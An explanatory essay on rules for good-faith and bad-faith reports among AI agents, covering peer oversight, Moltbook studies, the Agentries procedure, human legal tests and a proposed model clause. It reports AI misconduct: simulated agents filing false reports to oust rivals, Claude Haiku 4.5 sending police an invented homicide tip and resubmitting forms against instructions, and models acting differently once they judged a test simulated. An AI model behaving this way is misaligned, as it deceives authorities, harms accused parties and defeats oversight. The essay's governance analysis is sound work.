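# Good-faith reporting rules and penalties for bad-faith reports among AI agents

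## How AI agents report each other, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, on someone's behalf. One agent might run a firm's social media marketing, and another might buy its supplies. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and answers for it. Agents from many operators now share markets, social networks and workspaces, and the platforms that host them set rules of conduct, such as bans on spam or deceptive claims. Some regimes let agents help enforce these rules by reporting violations they see. A report can damage the accused agent's reputation or get it removed from the platform. However, reports can be mistaken, and agents have a reason to invent them about competitors.

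When an agent is sanctioned after a report, its operator bears the consequences. In March 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, changed its terms of service to make human users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*.

Self-governance here means that agents help detect, judge or punish violations, though people usually still write the rules. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, list four properties that make a group of agents a society. One is rules and governance, which set what agents may do, what they can see, how the platform settles conflicts and what follows from a violation. Another is that each agent pursues its own objective, or its user's, even when that objective conflicts with the aims of other agents or the platform. A planner, an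 executor and a reviewer that write software together lack this property because all three serve one goal. The reviewer therefore gains nothing from a false accusation, whereas a seller that reports a rival may gain a customer.

Agents can also write the rules themselves, though so far mainly in simulation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery, proposed laws as short computer programs and passed them by majority vote. The agents often drafted laws to expel a member, but when a law's preview showed who would be expelled, the law passed only 1.6% of the time. These expulsions were mostly meant to save a failing fishery, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents would vote on a peer that had broken a rule.

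### Why platforms turn to peers

The first reason to have agents report each other is that a trusted monitor for every agent is hard to scale when many parties deploy agents independently. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) make this point in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* and study rules that have agents supervise their peers instead. Competitors already see much of what their rivals do. In one of the paper's simulated markets, two chatbot services answer the same customer request and each sees both answers, so a service that notices a breach has done almost no extra work.

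Peers may also see conduct that a central monitor misses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a chain in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. A may have no practical way to watch C, while B deals with C directly. The paper therefore proposes that A check how well B monitors C, and that a trusted third party certify B's methods. The arrangement still depends on B's willingness to report what it finds.

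*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) makes a related argument for redundancy. In its example, a company lets a single agent decide which lake each factory dumps a pollutant into, then divides the decisions among three agents. The paper defines *k*-oversight as an arrangement in which at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (*k*+1)-oversight protects against *k* rogue agents that collude. This protection comes from how the company divides the decisions and doesn't require reports, but the same reasoning applies to reporting, because if the only peer that can see a violation is colluding in it, nobody will report it.

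Platforms can use dedicated overseer agents instead of peer reports. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes overseers, modelled on market regulators, that watch prices, bids and messages and can slow an agent down or call in a human reviewer. They have no stake in the rewards that the other agents compete for, which removes the obvious motive to lie. But they must run continuously and can judge only the activity that the platform lets them observe. Peer reporting takes fewer resources, and peers are often better placed to notice misconduct, but they have a stake in the outcome. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

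### Do agents correct each other unprompted?

A reporting regime also needs agents that object to violations. Most of the evidence on whether they do so unprompted comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style network where many of the agents run on software called OpenClaw. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought it in March, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*.

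Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. Using keywords, they identified instructional language ("run", "must", "how to") in 7,173 posts (18.4%), and counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Warnings made up a larger share of replies to instructional posts than of replies to other posts. Most comments were neither warnings nor endorsements, and endorsements outnumbered warnings across the whole sample.

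The finding is suggestive, but the method is coarse. Its trigger words included "use" and "should", which also appear in harmless posts. It would also count a comment that calls a piece of software risky as a reprimand of the agent that mentioned it. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction, so they could not tell whether a warning prevented anything.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger dataset and gives a clearer case of agents objecting to something specific. It followed 148,335 agents through Moltbook's first month, when a token-trading scheme flooded the site with machine-readable posts, which made up 57.2% of everything posted. In communities unrelated to such trading, the study found 886 distinct posts discussing the flood, of which 305 complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the flood had never reached.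 The complaints were few compared with the roughly 600,000 token posts, but the count leaves out those made in comments.

Objections on Moltbook also seem to achieve little. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compares five Moltbook communities with Reddit and finds that challenges to posts drew a reply from anyone 1.8% of the time on Moltbook and 58.8% on Reddit. A language model judged that the challenged author had made a substantive repair 2.4% of the time on Moltbook and 47.4% on Reddit. The keyword search used to find challenges was much less precise on Moltbook, which weakens the first comparison more than the second.

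It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from the agents themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that any human with an API key, the secret code that identifies an account to the site, could post as any registered agent. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. The site also had central moderation, contrary to what Manik and Wang assume. Its founder said that his own bot deleted spam and banned users, according to NBC News remarks relayed in Mediafax's *Moltbook*. At most, the Moltbook studies support the view that agents sometimes voice objections when they have no duty to report. Those objections carried no formal penalty for their targets.

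### A regime from start to finish: Agentries

Under a formal procedure, an agent's objection has consequences. Agentries is an online registry where AI agents prove their identity, advertise their skills and review one another. Its documentation page, *Governance*, which was online in April 2026, describes its procedure for reports. The page has no date or list of changes, so a reader cannot tell whether Agentries has amended the rules since then.

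An agent that finds an advertisement disguised as a review can report it to the Agentries registry. The report has four fields: a reason, free-text details, a timestamp and a cryptographic signature. The reason must be spam, harassment, false information, conflict of interest or "other". The signature ties the report to the reporter's registered identity. There is no separate field for evidence, and Agentries only advises reporters to include evidence or context where they can.

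Community members then have 48 hours to vote to uphold or dismiss the report. A decision needs at least 5 votes and 60% agreement, so three voters can uphold a report at the minimum turnout. The published rules don't bar the reporter, or a competitor of the accused agent, from voting.

An accused agent that loses the vote has 24 hours to appeal and give its reasons. The procedure provides no earlier chance for it to give its side. A jury of seven randomly selected members then has 48 hours to review the case, and each juror submits a vote with written reasoning. A contested case can therefore take up to five days: two for the vote, one for the appeal and two for the jury. Only the accused agent can appeal, so a reporter has no recourse if the voters dismiss an accurate report.

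The penalties are removal of the review from public view, a loss of 5 to 20 reputation points depending on severity, and temporary suspension. Reputation runs from 0 to 100. Agentries' *Reviews & Reputation* sets out the calculation, a weighted average of the ratings that an agent has received, on a scale of 1 to 10, multiplied by ten. Each rating has the weight

weight = e^(−age in days / 180),

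so a six-month-old review counts for about 37% as much as one from today. An agent with a score of 85.5 that loses 20 points drops to 65.5, the equivalent of going from "excellent" reviews to "average" ones. That can cost its operator business, since the registry places agents with high reputations first in searches, according to Agentries' *Built for AI agents*. Old reviews fade under the formula, but the documentation has no corresponding rule for penalty points.

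Agentries tells reporters to "only report genuine violations" but lists no penalty for those who break this rule. The omission is odd, because the same page lists "competitor sabotage" as a ground for reporting a review. It has no equivalent ground for sabotage through false reports. A victim could perhaps report the false reporter under "other", since the page allows reports against agents as well as reviews, but its worked example covers only a review.

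It is also unclear how much the procedure is used, so it is best read as a published design with no known track record. The command overview in Agentries' *API Reference* lists none for reports, votes, appeals or juries, and the registry's home page includes "basic reputation" among its live features but not governance.

Votes among AI agents may not work as they do among people, even when the procedure is followed exactly. Johnson (2026), in a proposal for how agents could curate shared knowledge, identifies three weaknesses. Agents that run on the same or similar models do not judge independently, so seven jurors may all make the same mistake. Language models also tend to agree with whoever has spoken, a tendency called sycophancy, which undermines deliberation. Finally, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions is hard to deter because it will not remember the penalty. Its operator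 will remember, which is one argument for ensuring that the penalty affects the operator.

### True and false reports, good and bad faith

Whether a report is true and whether the reporter acted in good faith are separate questions. A report is false if its claim is untrue, whatever the reporter believed. It is made in good faith if the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe the claim when filing, even if the claim later proves wrong. It is made in bad faith if the reporter knew the claim was untrue or did not care whether it was true. The table shows the four combinations for a marketplace that bans fake customer reviews.

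| | Good faith | Bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| True report | An agent finds ten identical reviews under different names and reports the seller, which did write them all. | An agent accuses a rival of faking reviews without reading any, and the rival happens to have faked some. |
| False report | An agent reports ten identical reviews, but a software fault had duplicated one real customer's text. | An agent knows that its rival's reviews are real and reports them as fake to push the rival down the search results. |

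A vote like the one at Agentries can establish, at best, whether the report was true, but not what the reporter knew. The two agents whose reports were false receive the same verdict, "dismiss", although one made a sensible mistake and the other lied. The agent that accused its rival without knowing whether the accusation was true has its report upheld, and the platform would have no reason, from the outcome alone, to be wary of that agent's next report.

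Some reports are hard to classify as good or bad faith. An agent might sincerely believe an accusation on very poor grounds, which meets neither definition. Or it might search a rival's history for a real violation in revenge for an earlier report. Some rules treat a retaliatory report as bad faith even when it is entirely true, and legal systems differ on what counts as bad faith. However the report is classified, a platform that dismisses a true report because of its motive leaves a real violation unpunished.

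### The two errors

A regime can punish agents that kept the rules and miss agents that broke them. Ye and Steinhardt score their mechanisms on both the true positive rate, which is the share of violators that the regime sanctions, and the false positive rate, which is the share of rule-abiding agents that it sanctions. Either rate alone would be misleading, because a platform could catch every violator by expelling all agents, or avoid harming innocent agents by expelling none.

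When most agents follow the rules, even a small false positive rate can mean that many of the agents punished are innocent. Suppose 20 agents in a market of 200 break the rules. A system that catches 80% of violators and wrongly sanctions 5% of the other agents will punish 16 violators and 9 innocent agents, so more than a third of those punished will have done nothing wrong.

Measures against one error often increase the other. Requiring a minimum number of votes makes it harder for a few agents to bring down a rival, but under the Agentries rule, an accurate report that gets only four votes leads to no decision. Penalizing every dismissed report would make lying riskier, but it would also punish the agent that reported the ten duplicated reviews. An honest agent in that position could avoid the risk next time by not reporting.

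## Defining good faith and bad faith

Whether that honest agent could be penalized depends on how the rules define bad faith. Rules written for people use five main tests, alone or in combination, and each requires proof of something different about the reporter.

The narrowest test of bad faith is whether the reporter knew its claim was untrue. This test does not cover an agent that never checked, so anyone who wants to harass a competitor can avoid penalties by not checking. A recklessness test also covers a reporter that did not care whether its accusation was true. In criminal law, recklessness usually means that the person was aware of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Someone still has to show what the reporter was thinking, but evidence that it ignored a warning sign can be enough.

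Under a test of reasonable grounds, the verifier asks whether a sensible reporter with the same facts would have believed the accusation. The verifier can often answer this from the record alone, but a sincere reporter with poor judgement would fail the test. The test is therefore better suited to deciding whom to protect than whom to punish.

Under a motive test, what matters is why the reporter filed. A report made to harass, silence or get even counts as abuse.

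Finally, a platform can count rejected reports and treat a pattern of them as bad faith. This avoids judging anyone's state of mind, but a raw count can penalize the wrong agent. Suppose one agent files 200 honest reports and is right 95% of the time, while another files six and invents them all. The honest agent has ten rejections and the liar has six, so a rule that suspends reporters after eight rejections suspends only the honest one. A rule based on the share of reports rejected handles this pair correctly but is unreliable for newcomers. If honest reporters are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, about 1 in 125 will have their first three reports rejected.

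### Three rules written for people

The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. It uses two of these tests for different purposes. Article 6 protects reporters who had "reasonable grounds to believe" their information was true when they reported it. Article 23 requires member states to penalise people who "knowingly" reported false information, and to provide for compensation for any resulting damage. Under Recital 32, part of the preamble, reporters' motives are irrelevant to whether they receive protection.

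Some reports fall between the two thresholds. An employee who accuses a manager of fraud based on a rumour, and sincerely believes it, probably lacks reasonable grounds and so loses the Directive's protection against dismissal. But the employee did not lie, so Article 23 requires no penalty. National law can cover some of these cases. Germany's 2023 whistleblower law, for example, makes a reporter pay for damage caused by a false report if the reporter was grossly negligent.

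An AI agent has no rights under the Directive, which defines a reporting person as a natural person. The Directive's structure is still useful for writing rules for agents, because it shows that a regime doesn't have to sort every report into good or bad faith and can leave a middle group of poorly grounded reports that lead to neither protection nor punishment.

US copyright law sets a lower standard for reporters. A copyright owner can have a website's host remove material by sending a notice, which must state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use. Under section 512(f) of the Copyright Act, the sender is liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees, if the sender "knowingly materially misrepresents" that the material is infringing. To recover those damages, the person whose material was removed must show what the sender knew.

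In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a federal appeals court decided how much good faith requires. Michael Rossi's website advertised full-length films for download, and the association sent notices without trying to download one. Rossi said there were none to download. The court held that good faith here is subjective, so a sender who makes an honest mistake is not liable, even if the mistake was unreasonable. This is the actual knowledge standard described above, rather than the reasonable grounds standard.

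The same court added a procedural duty in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.*, decided in 2015 and amended in 2016. Universal had asked YouTube to remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use (use the law permits without a licence) before sending a notice. An owner can be liable for skipping this step, but not for considering fair use and reaching the wrong conclusion. The court also accepted wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but only if the sender already believed that the use was probably fair and deliberately avoided finding out. Stephanie Lenz, who had posted the video, could not show that Universal met this test.

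Neither *Lenz* nor *Disney v. Hotfile* (2013) settled whether a belief formed only by software can count as a good-faith belief. In the first version of its *Lenz* opinion, the court suggested, without deciding, that screening by computer algorithm might be a good-faith way to handle large volumes of material, but it deleted that passage in 2016. In *Hotfile*, Warner Bros. had used software to find files and send notices, some of them about files it did not own. A Florida court left a jury to decide whether Warner had knowingly demanded the removal of such files, but the parties settled before trial.

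Section 512(f) has made notices easy to send and almost free of risk for the sender. Few people have recovered damages under it. That may be tolerable when the sender is a film studio with a reputation and a legal department, but an agent that could file a thousand reports an hour under the same standard would have little reason to check any of them.

Platforms can also ban misuse of their reporting tools. Cantina, a social app whose users can report accounts, rooms and bots, has a "Serial Flagger" policy. It prohibits knowingly false or fabricated reports, reports meant to harass or silence other users, coordinated campaigns, reports that retaliate in personal disputes, and repeated reports about content that moderators have already ruled on. The policy combines the tests of knowledge, motive and pattern. Cantina can temporarily suspend offenders' reporting privileges or take action against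 their accounts.

Cantina also promises never to penalise a good-faith report just because it led to no enforcement, and it invites users who are unsure about a violation to report it anyway. These assurances matter more to an honest reporter than the list of offences. But the policy doesn't define good faith. Moderators judge abuse by "patterns of behavior, context, and intent", so they have a lot of discretion and reporters can't easily predict the result.

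Mastodon's *Community Standards*, which cover two large servers of that social network, have a much shorter equivalent rule. They prohibit "mass false reporting" under the heading "Participate in good faith". Read literally, the rule does not cover a single malicious lie or many accurate but vindictive reports, and it is unclear whether many honest mistakes would break it.

### A true report filed in revenge

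The tests differ most on reports that are accurate but spiteful. Suppose seller A reports seller B for a misleading product description, and B loses its place in the search results. B's agent then reads two years of A's listings, finds three fake reviews and reports them with evidence. B acted properly under a belief test such as the Directive's, but under Cantina's wording B used the report system to retaliate, and the policy makes no exception for accurate reports.

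The main argument for the belief test is that the fake reviews exist, and customers are better off when the platform removes them, whatever B's motive. Motives are also hard to prove and often mixed. B may resent A and also dislike fake reviews. A motive test is especially unsuitable for peer reporting in a market, where reporters usually gain when the platform punishes a rival. If self-interest made a report abusive, few reports there would qualify as good faith, and every accused agent would start its defence by attacking the reporter's motives.

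The argument for the motive test is that the threat of retaliation can deter the first report. If A knows that B will respond to a report by searching A's whole history for violations, A may decide to keep quiet. The threat is stronger on platforms with more rules, because almost every agent will have broken a minor one. Enforcement then falls on agents that have angered someone willing to search their records. The effort of such a search limits how often people do it, but an AI agent can read two years of listings in minutes, which makes the threat more credible and easier to carry out.

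British law once required human whistleblowers to act in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that this meant more than honest belief. The employee reasonably believed her allegations, but she lost protection because she had made them mainly out of personal antagonism. Parliament changed the rule in 2013 so that a bad motive no longer removes protection, though a tribunal may cut the employee's compensation by up to 25% because of it.

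Even the Directive considers motive in some places. It forbids retaliation against a reporter and defines retaliation partly by what prompted it. If B were A's employer and responded to A's report by looking for old misconduct by A, a court would have to ask why B had started looking. But the definition also requires that the detriment be "unjustified", so an employer may still be able to act on serious misconduct that it really found.

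On balance, the belief test is the better basis for defining bad faith, and a platform can handle revenge with separate rules. It can refuse reports of minor violations older than, say, 90 days, which would make searching through two years of listings mostly pointless. It can also punish threats such as "withdraw your report or I will report you", because they do harm whether or not the threatened report would be true. Under both rules, the platform can still act on a serious violation even if it dislikes the reporter.

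### The Philadelphia homicide tip

These tests are harder to apply to a language model, as a case from 2026 shows. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites.

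The model was in an automated test, and its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. One page it reached was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which has a form for tips from the public.

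Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to contact it if this was relevant. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model also left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have replied.

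The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police have not explained why, so it is unclear whether the filter detected a fabrication or flagged the message only because it was anonymous. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, for the Associated Press, that the department learned of the tip only when Anthropic told it, and then found the submission in the site's records.

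Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company then ended the test process and added a validation step for future tests, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October and that a meeting followed the next day. Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October, a discrepancy noted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

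In this case, an AI agent reported to a human authority. The agent had no rival to harm and identified no suspect, so the case is an imperfect model for reports between competing agents. By contrast, in a human case from the same city, Philadelphia police charged a man in 2014 with falsifying reports after a call in which, they said, he had falsely accused two men of a fatal shooting. Officers brought both men in for questioning before releasing them, the Associated Press (2014) reported.

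The offence that covers such calls does not fit Haiku 4.5. Knowingly giving the police a false report is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, but the law refers to "a person" (Geo News, 2026), and the model is not a person in law. The offence includes giving information about a crime "when he knows he has no information" about it, which closely describes the tip, since the model had only a public web page. US criminal law can treat a company as a person, but a prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip in July.

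A platform that writes its own rules can decide that they apply to agents. The five tests would then give the following results.

| Test | Is the tip in bad faith? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Disputed | The model had the page's text, which contained no description to match. It may have regarded its message as sample text. |
| Recklessness | Probably | It sent a factual claim to a working police form with nothing to support it. |
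| Reasonable grounds | It fails the test for good faith | It had no information of its own about the killing. |
| Improper motive | No | It had no known grudge, rival or prospect of gain. |
| Pattern of rejected reports | No | Only one such tip is known, and it was anonymous. |

The dispute about knowledge depends on Anthropic's reading of the transcript. The company thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says this view "may change with further analysis". If this is right, Haiku 4.5 resembled someone who fills in a form with made-up details to show how it works and then sends it. That person knows the statement is untrue but doesn't expect anybody to rely on it. A rule requiring knowledge of falsity would cover this person, but one requiring intent to deceive would not. Drafters who write "knowingly false" should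 decide which rule they mean.

Recklessness raises a similar problem. If it requires awareness of a risk, then a model that took the form for practice material may not have been reckless. If it describes conduct, the model was reckless because it made a factual claim with no basis, through a channel that real investigators use. Developers already treat recklessness in models as measurable from behaviour. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic lists it among the traits its evaluations test for. A platform can do the same without deciding whether a language model has beliefs in the way a person does.

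The police complaint was also about conduct. The department objected to "an AI system presenting fabricated information" as if it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide, and that objection holds whatever the model intended.

### Evidence of what an agent intended

When a rule depends on a reporter's knowledge or motive, someone has to prove that knowledge or motive. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators evidence they rarely have about people. For example, an agent might write that a rival's reviews look genuine but that a report would get the rival suspended. Some agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations reasoned explicitly about removing competitors.

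Such text is useful but can mislead, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its choice or give a more respectable reason. Anthropic cautions that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its explanations alone, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). This weakens both the company's charitable reading of the Philadelphia transcript and any harsher one.

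Incriminating reasoning should count for more than innocent reasoning. An agent has no obvious reason to write down a plan to lie unless the plan affects what it does next, but an operator can easily train or instruct an agent to begin each report by stating its honest concern. The operator also usually holds the transcript and could edit it or fail to produce it. A platform that wants to rely on reasoning therefore needs operators to keep unaltered logs. It should also expect incriminating passages to become rarer once operators know that it reads them.

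An agent's choice of targets is harder to disguise. The platform should compare those targets with what the agent saw, which it can often reconstruct from its access records. Suppose an agent files 40 reports, 36 of them about three direct competitors. If those competitors account for 10% of the listings the agent viewed and break the rules as often as others do, an even-handed reporter would have filed about four reports against them. But if the agent works mostly in the same part of the market and the competitors account for 85% of what it sees, the expected number is 34, and 36 is unremarkable. The evidence of selective targeting is stronger if the agent also saw a business partner commit the same violation and did not report it. Even then, selective targeting is evidence of motive and does not show that any of the 36 reports was false.

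Repetition is weaker evidence of bad faith in an agent than in a person. A person who makes the same false accusation 20 times has had 20 chances to reconsider, but an agent that misreads a rule may misread it the same way every time. Search Engine Journal reports that in another of Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times despite instructions to stop before the final step, each time expecting another confirmation page. To the recipient, those submissions could have looked like deliberate harassment.

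Repeating a report suggests bad faith only if the reporter has been told the outcome of the earlier one. Cantina sensibly bans repeated reports about the same content only after the moderators have made a determination. For AI agents, the platform should send the determination to the operator as well, because an agent without memory between sessions may never see it.

Investigators can also rerun an agent, which they cannot do with a person. They could show the agent the same listing 100 times under its rival's name and 100 times under a stranger's. If it reports the rival in 90 runs and the stranger in 10, the rivalry is affecting its reports. The result means little unless the reruns use the same model, instructions, tools and stored memory as the original run.

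The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Anthropic reproduced its cybersecurity incidents in simulation, the models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, the company was cautious about applying the results to the real world. An agent that wrote "this is only a test" before filing a false report would be similarly hard to judge, because the remark could be a sincere mistake or an excuse.

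### Whose intent should count

Given these difficulties, a platform might prefer to ask only what the operator intended. Operators can read the rules, remember a penalty and pay for damage. Their instructions to the agent are also easier to interpret than the agent's reasoning. The law already has ways to decide what a company knew.

Under a test of the operator's intent, there was no bad faith in the Philadelphia case, because Anthropic did not want its model to contact the police and its instructions show some effort to prevent harm. Operators in a market could easily exploit this gap. An operator could tell its agent to raise sales by any permitted means, never read the agent's reports, and truthfully deny knowing that it had lied about a competitor. The wilful blindness doctrine in *Lenz* would help little, because it applies only to someone who already suspects the truth, so an operator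 would be safer the less it checked.

Looking only at the agent has the opposite defect, because an operator could give its agent forged screenshots of a rival's misconduct. The agent would then have reasonable grounds for a report that its operator knew to be false.

The better approach is to count what either the agent or its operator knew. Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, and a platform can do something similar by contract. When an operator registers an agent, it can agree that the platform will treat the information in the agent's records as known to the operator. This avoids any argument about whether the agent is a person or has a mind. It also gives the operator a reason to supervise the agent, since it can no longer use its failure to check the records as a defence.

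The operator's knowledge after filing also matters. From 28 September, Anthropic knew that a false statement was in a police database under the heading of an unsolved killing. Its position had changed since July, and a definition based only on the moment of filing would leave out that change.

### A model clause

The following clause is a proposal for a platform on which AI agents report each other. No platform has tested it.

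A report is in good faith if, at the time of filing, the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe that the conduct it describes took place and broke a rule. A report is in bad faith if, at the time of filing, the reporter or its operator knew that a material statement in it was untrue, or the reporter stated as fact something material for which it had no supporting information. Neither the reporter's motive nor the report's rejection is enough on its own to put a report in bad faith. However, filing the same report again without new information is bad faith once the platform has given the operator its reasons for the rejection. An operator that learns that a material statement in a report is untrue must correct it within two days, or the platform will treat the report as one in bad faith. A finding of bad faith does not decide whether the accused agent broke a rule.

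The phrase "at the time of filing" protects the agent that reported ten duplicated reviews, because the software fault was discovered only later. "Reasonable grounds" comes from Article 6 of the Directive and lets the verifier work from a record of what the agent had seen. The agent must have grounds for saying both that the conduct happened and that it broke the rules, so an agent that accurately describes a harmless post but calls it a violation needs some basis in the rules for that claim.

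In paragraph 2, "material" excludes errors that could not affect the decision, such as a wrong timestamp. "Knew that a material statement in the report was untrue" requires knowledge of falsity but not intent to deceive, so the platform avoids the argument about sample text. "The reporter or its operator" covers the forged screenshots. "Stated as fact" allows an agent to report a suspicion labelled as one, though the label is no defence if the agent or its operator knows that the suspicion is unfounded.

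The words "no supporting information" serve as a recklessness test without requiring proof of what the agent was thinking. They cover the agent that accused its rival without reading any reviews, and they would have covered the Philadelphia tip. The test is deliberately easy to pass. A report with some support but less than reasonable grounds is in neither good nor bad faith, like the employee's rumour under the Directive, and the platform would reject it without a penalty.

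This is also the most contestable part of the clause. Language models sometimes invent details with no apparent purpose, and "bad faith" is a harsh name for that. A platform could call such reports "unsupported" and punish them less severely than lies. It should not exempt them, because an invented detail harms the accused agent as much as a lie does. The reporting agent's operator is also the party that can make it check each claim against a source before filing.

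Paragraph 3 follows the Directive on motive. The word "alone" allows a verifier to use a grudge as evidence that the reporter knew its claim was false. Paragraph 4 gives honest reporters the same assurance that Cantina offers and allows punishment for repetition only after notice.

The two-day limit in paragraph 5 is a judgement about what is practical, and a platform could choose another. Anthropic took nine or ten days to tell the police, which it attributes to a technical review. An accused agent removed from a market could lose a lot of business in that time. Operators may also be tempted to avoid the duty by not reviewing old reports, but paragraph 2 limits the benefit of this, since a report with no supporting information is in bad faith whether or not the operator reads it.

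Paragraph 6 covers reports that are correct guesses. The agent that accused its rival without reading the reviews can be penalized for guessing, and the rival is still accountable for faking them.

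## Deciding what a report must contain

The model clause depends on what a reporter knew when it filed and whether it had information to support each statement, so a verifier can apply the clause only if the report records both.

Suppose a marketplace bans payment for reviews. A hotel's buying agent places an order with Lumen Lamps, and the seller's agent offers it a partial refund in return for a five-star review. The buying agent could report this in one line: "Lumen Lamps is buying five-star reviews and should be removed." The accusation may be right, but it gives the verifier little to check. The verifier could read every message that Lumen's agent has sent, or ask the reporter for details. If it searched and found nothing, it still wouldn't know whether the reporter had made the story up or the offers had gone out by email.

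The same accusation could also arrive as a complete report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Buying agent B-207, operated by Harbour Hotels, signed with its registered key |
| Accused agent | Account S-418, selling as Lumen Lamps |
| Rule | 6.2, no payment for reviews |
| Time and place | 14 May, 10:32 UTC, order 88213, message 7 |
| Observed | The seller's agent offered a $15 refund for a five-star review. |
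| Inferred | Other customers may have had the same offer, because the message reads like a template. |
| Evidence | Message 7 in the platform's records, and B-207's own log of the conversation |
| Confidence | 95% that the offer broke the rule, 60% that other customers received it |
| Conflict of interest | Harbour Hotels has an open refund dispute with Lumen over this order. |
| Declaration | The log is unedited, and B-207 did not ask for the offer. |

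The verifier can now open message 7 and compare it with rule 6.2 in a few minutes. It can test the inference by searching Lumen's other orders for the same wording. If message 7 is a delivery notice, B-207 has made a specific untrue statement about a message it had received, which is much better evidence of bad faith than a vague accusation that was never confirmed.

### What each field is for

The reporter's identity lets the platform ask questions, look up earlier reports and penalise a lie. The report should name the operator as well as the agent, because one company could run 20 agents and file the same accusation through each. A cryptographic signature shows that the sender held the agent's registered key and that nobody has since altered the text, but it is no evidence that the text is true.

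A platform can know who filed a report without telling the accused agent. The EU's Digital Services Act takes this approach for people who report illegal content online. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a notice to a host normally includes the sender's name and email address. When the host restricts the content, it tells the affected user who sent the notice only "where strictly necessary".

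The accused agent's account number is more useful than its name or model, since many sellers' agents may run on the same model. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing and proposed forms for reporting problems with AI systems and found that most collected little more than the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also needed to know the version and how the user had accessed the model. In a marketplace, the platform can get these details from the agent's operator once it has the account number.

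The reporter shouldn't have to work out who was behind the account that sent a message. A customer, for example, sees only the account. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving an agent should record. They point out that an agent may act with a user's permissions or under its own identity, and that its task may have come from another agent.

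Naming the rule makes the reporter compare the conduct with the rule's wording before filing, and it narrows the verifier's search. Broad categories like those at Agentries are quicker to fill in but less useful, because "false information" could refer to a price, a review or an identity. Reporters will sometimes pick the wrong rule, so the verifier should be free to apply the right one.

The verifier needs the time and place to know where to look and when the evidence might disappear. Recorded times can be unreliable because agents and their tools run on separate machines. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the difficulties of reconstructing an incident. A message number that the platform itself assigned avoids the problem.

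Separate fields for observation and inference let an agent label its suspicions, as the model clause allows. They also reveal inferences that an agent may not realise it has made. An agent using a website might record a click on one part of a page and report that it "approved the order". Pustozerova and colleagues call this difference between a low-level event and its meaning a "semantic gap". If the report includes both the click and the interpretation, the verifier can check whether the button said "approve".

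The form should not require reporters to explain why the accused agent acted as it did. A customer can't tell whether Lumen's operator ordered the offers or the agent read a web page with hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts about a new form, academic researchers objected to a section on the causes of a flaw because reporters often can't know them.

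Stated confidence can help a platform decide what to check first, provided that exaggerating counts against the reporter. One way to ensure this is to score each report by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the report is true, 0 if false), and to favour reporters with low average scores. An agent whose reports are true 70% of the time will average 0.21 if it always states 70%, and about 0.29 if it always states 99%.

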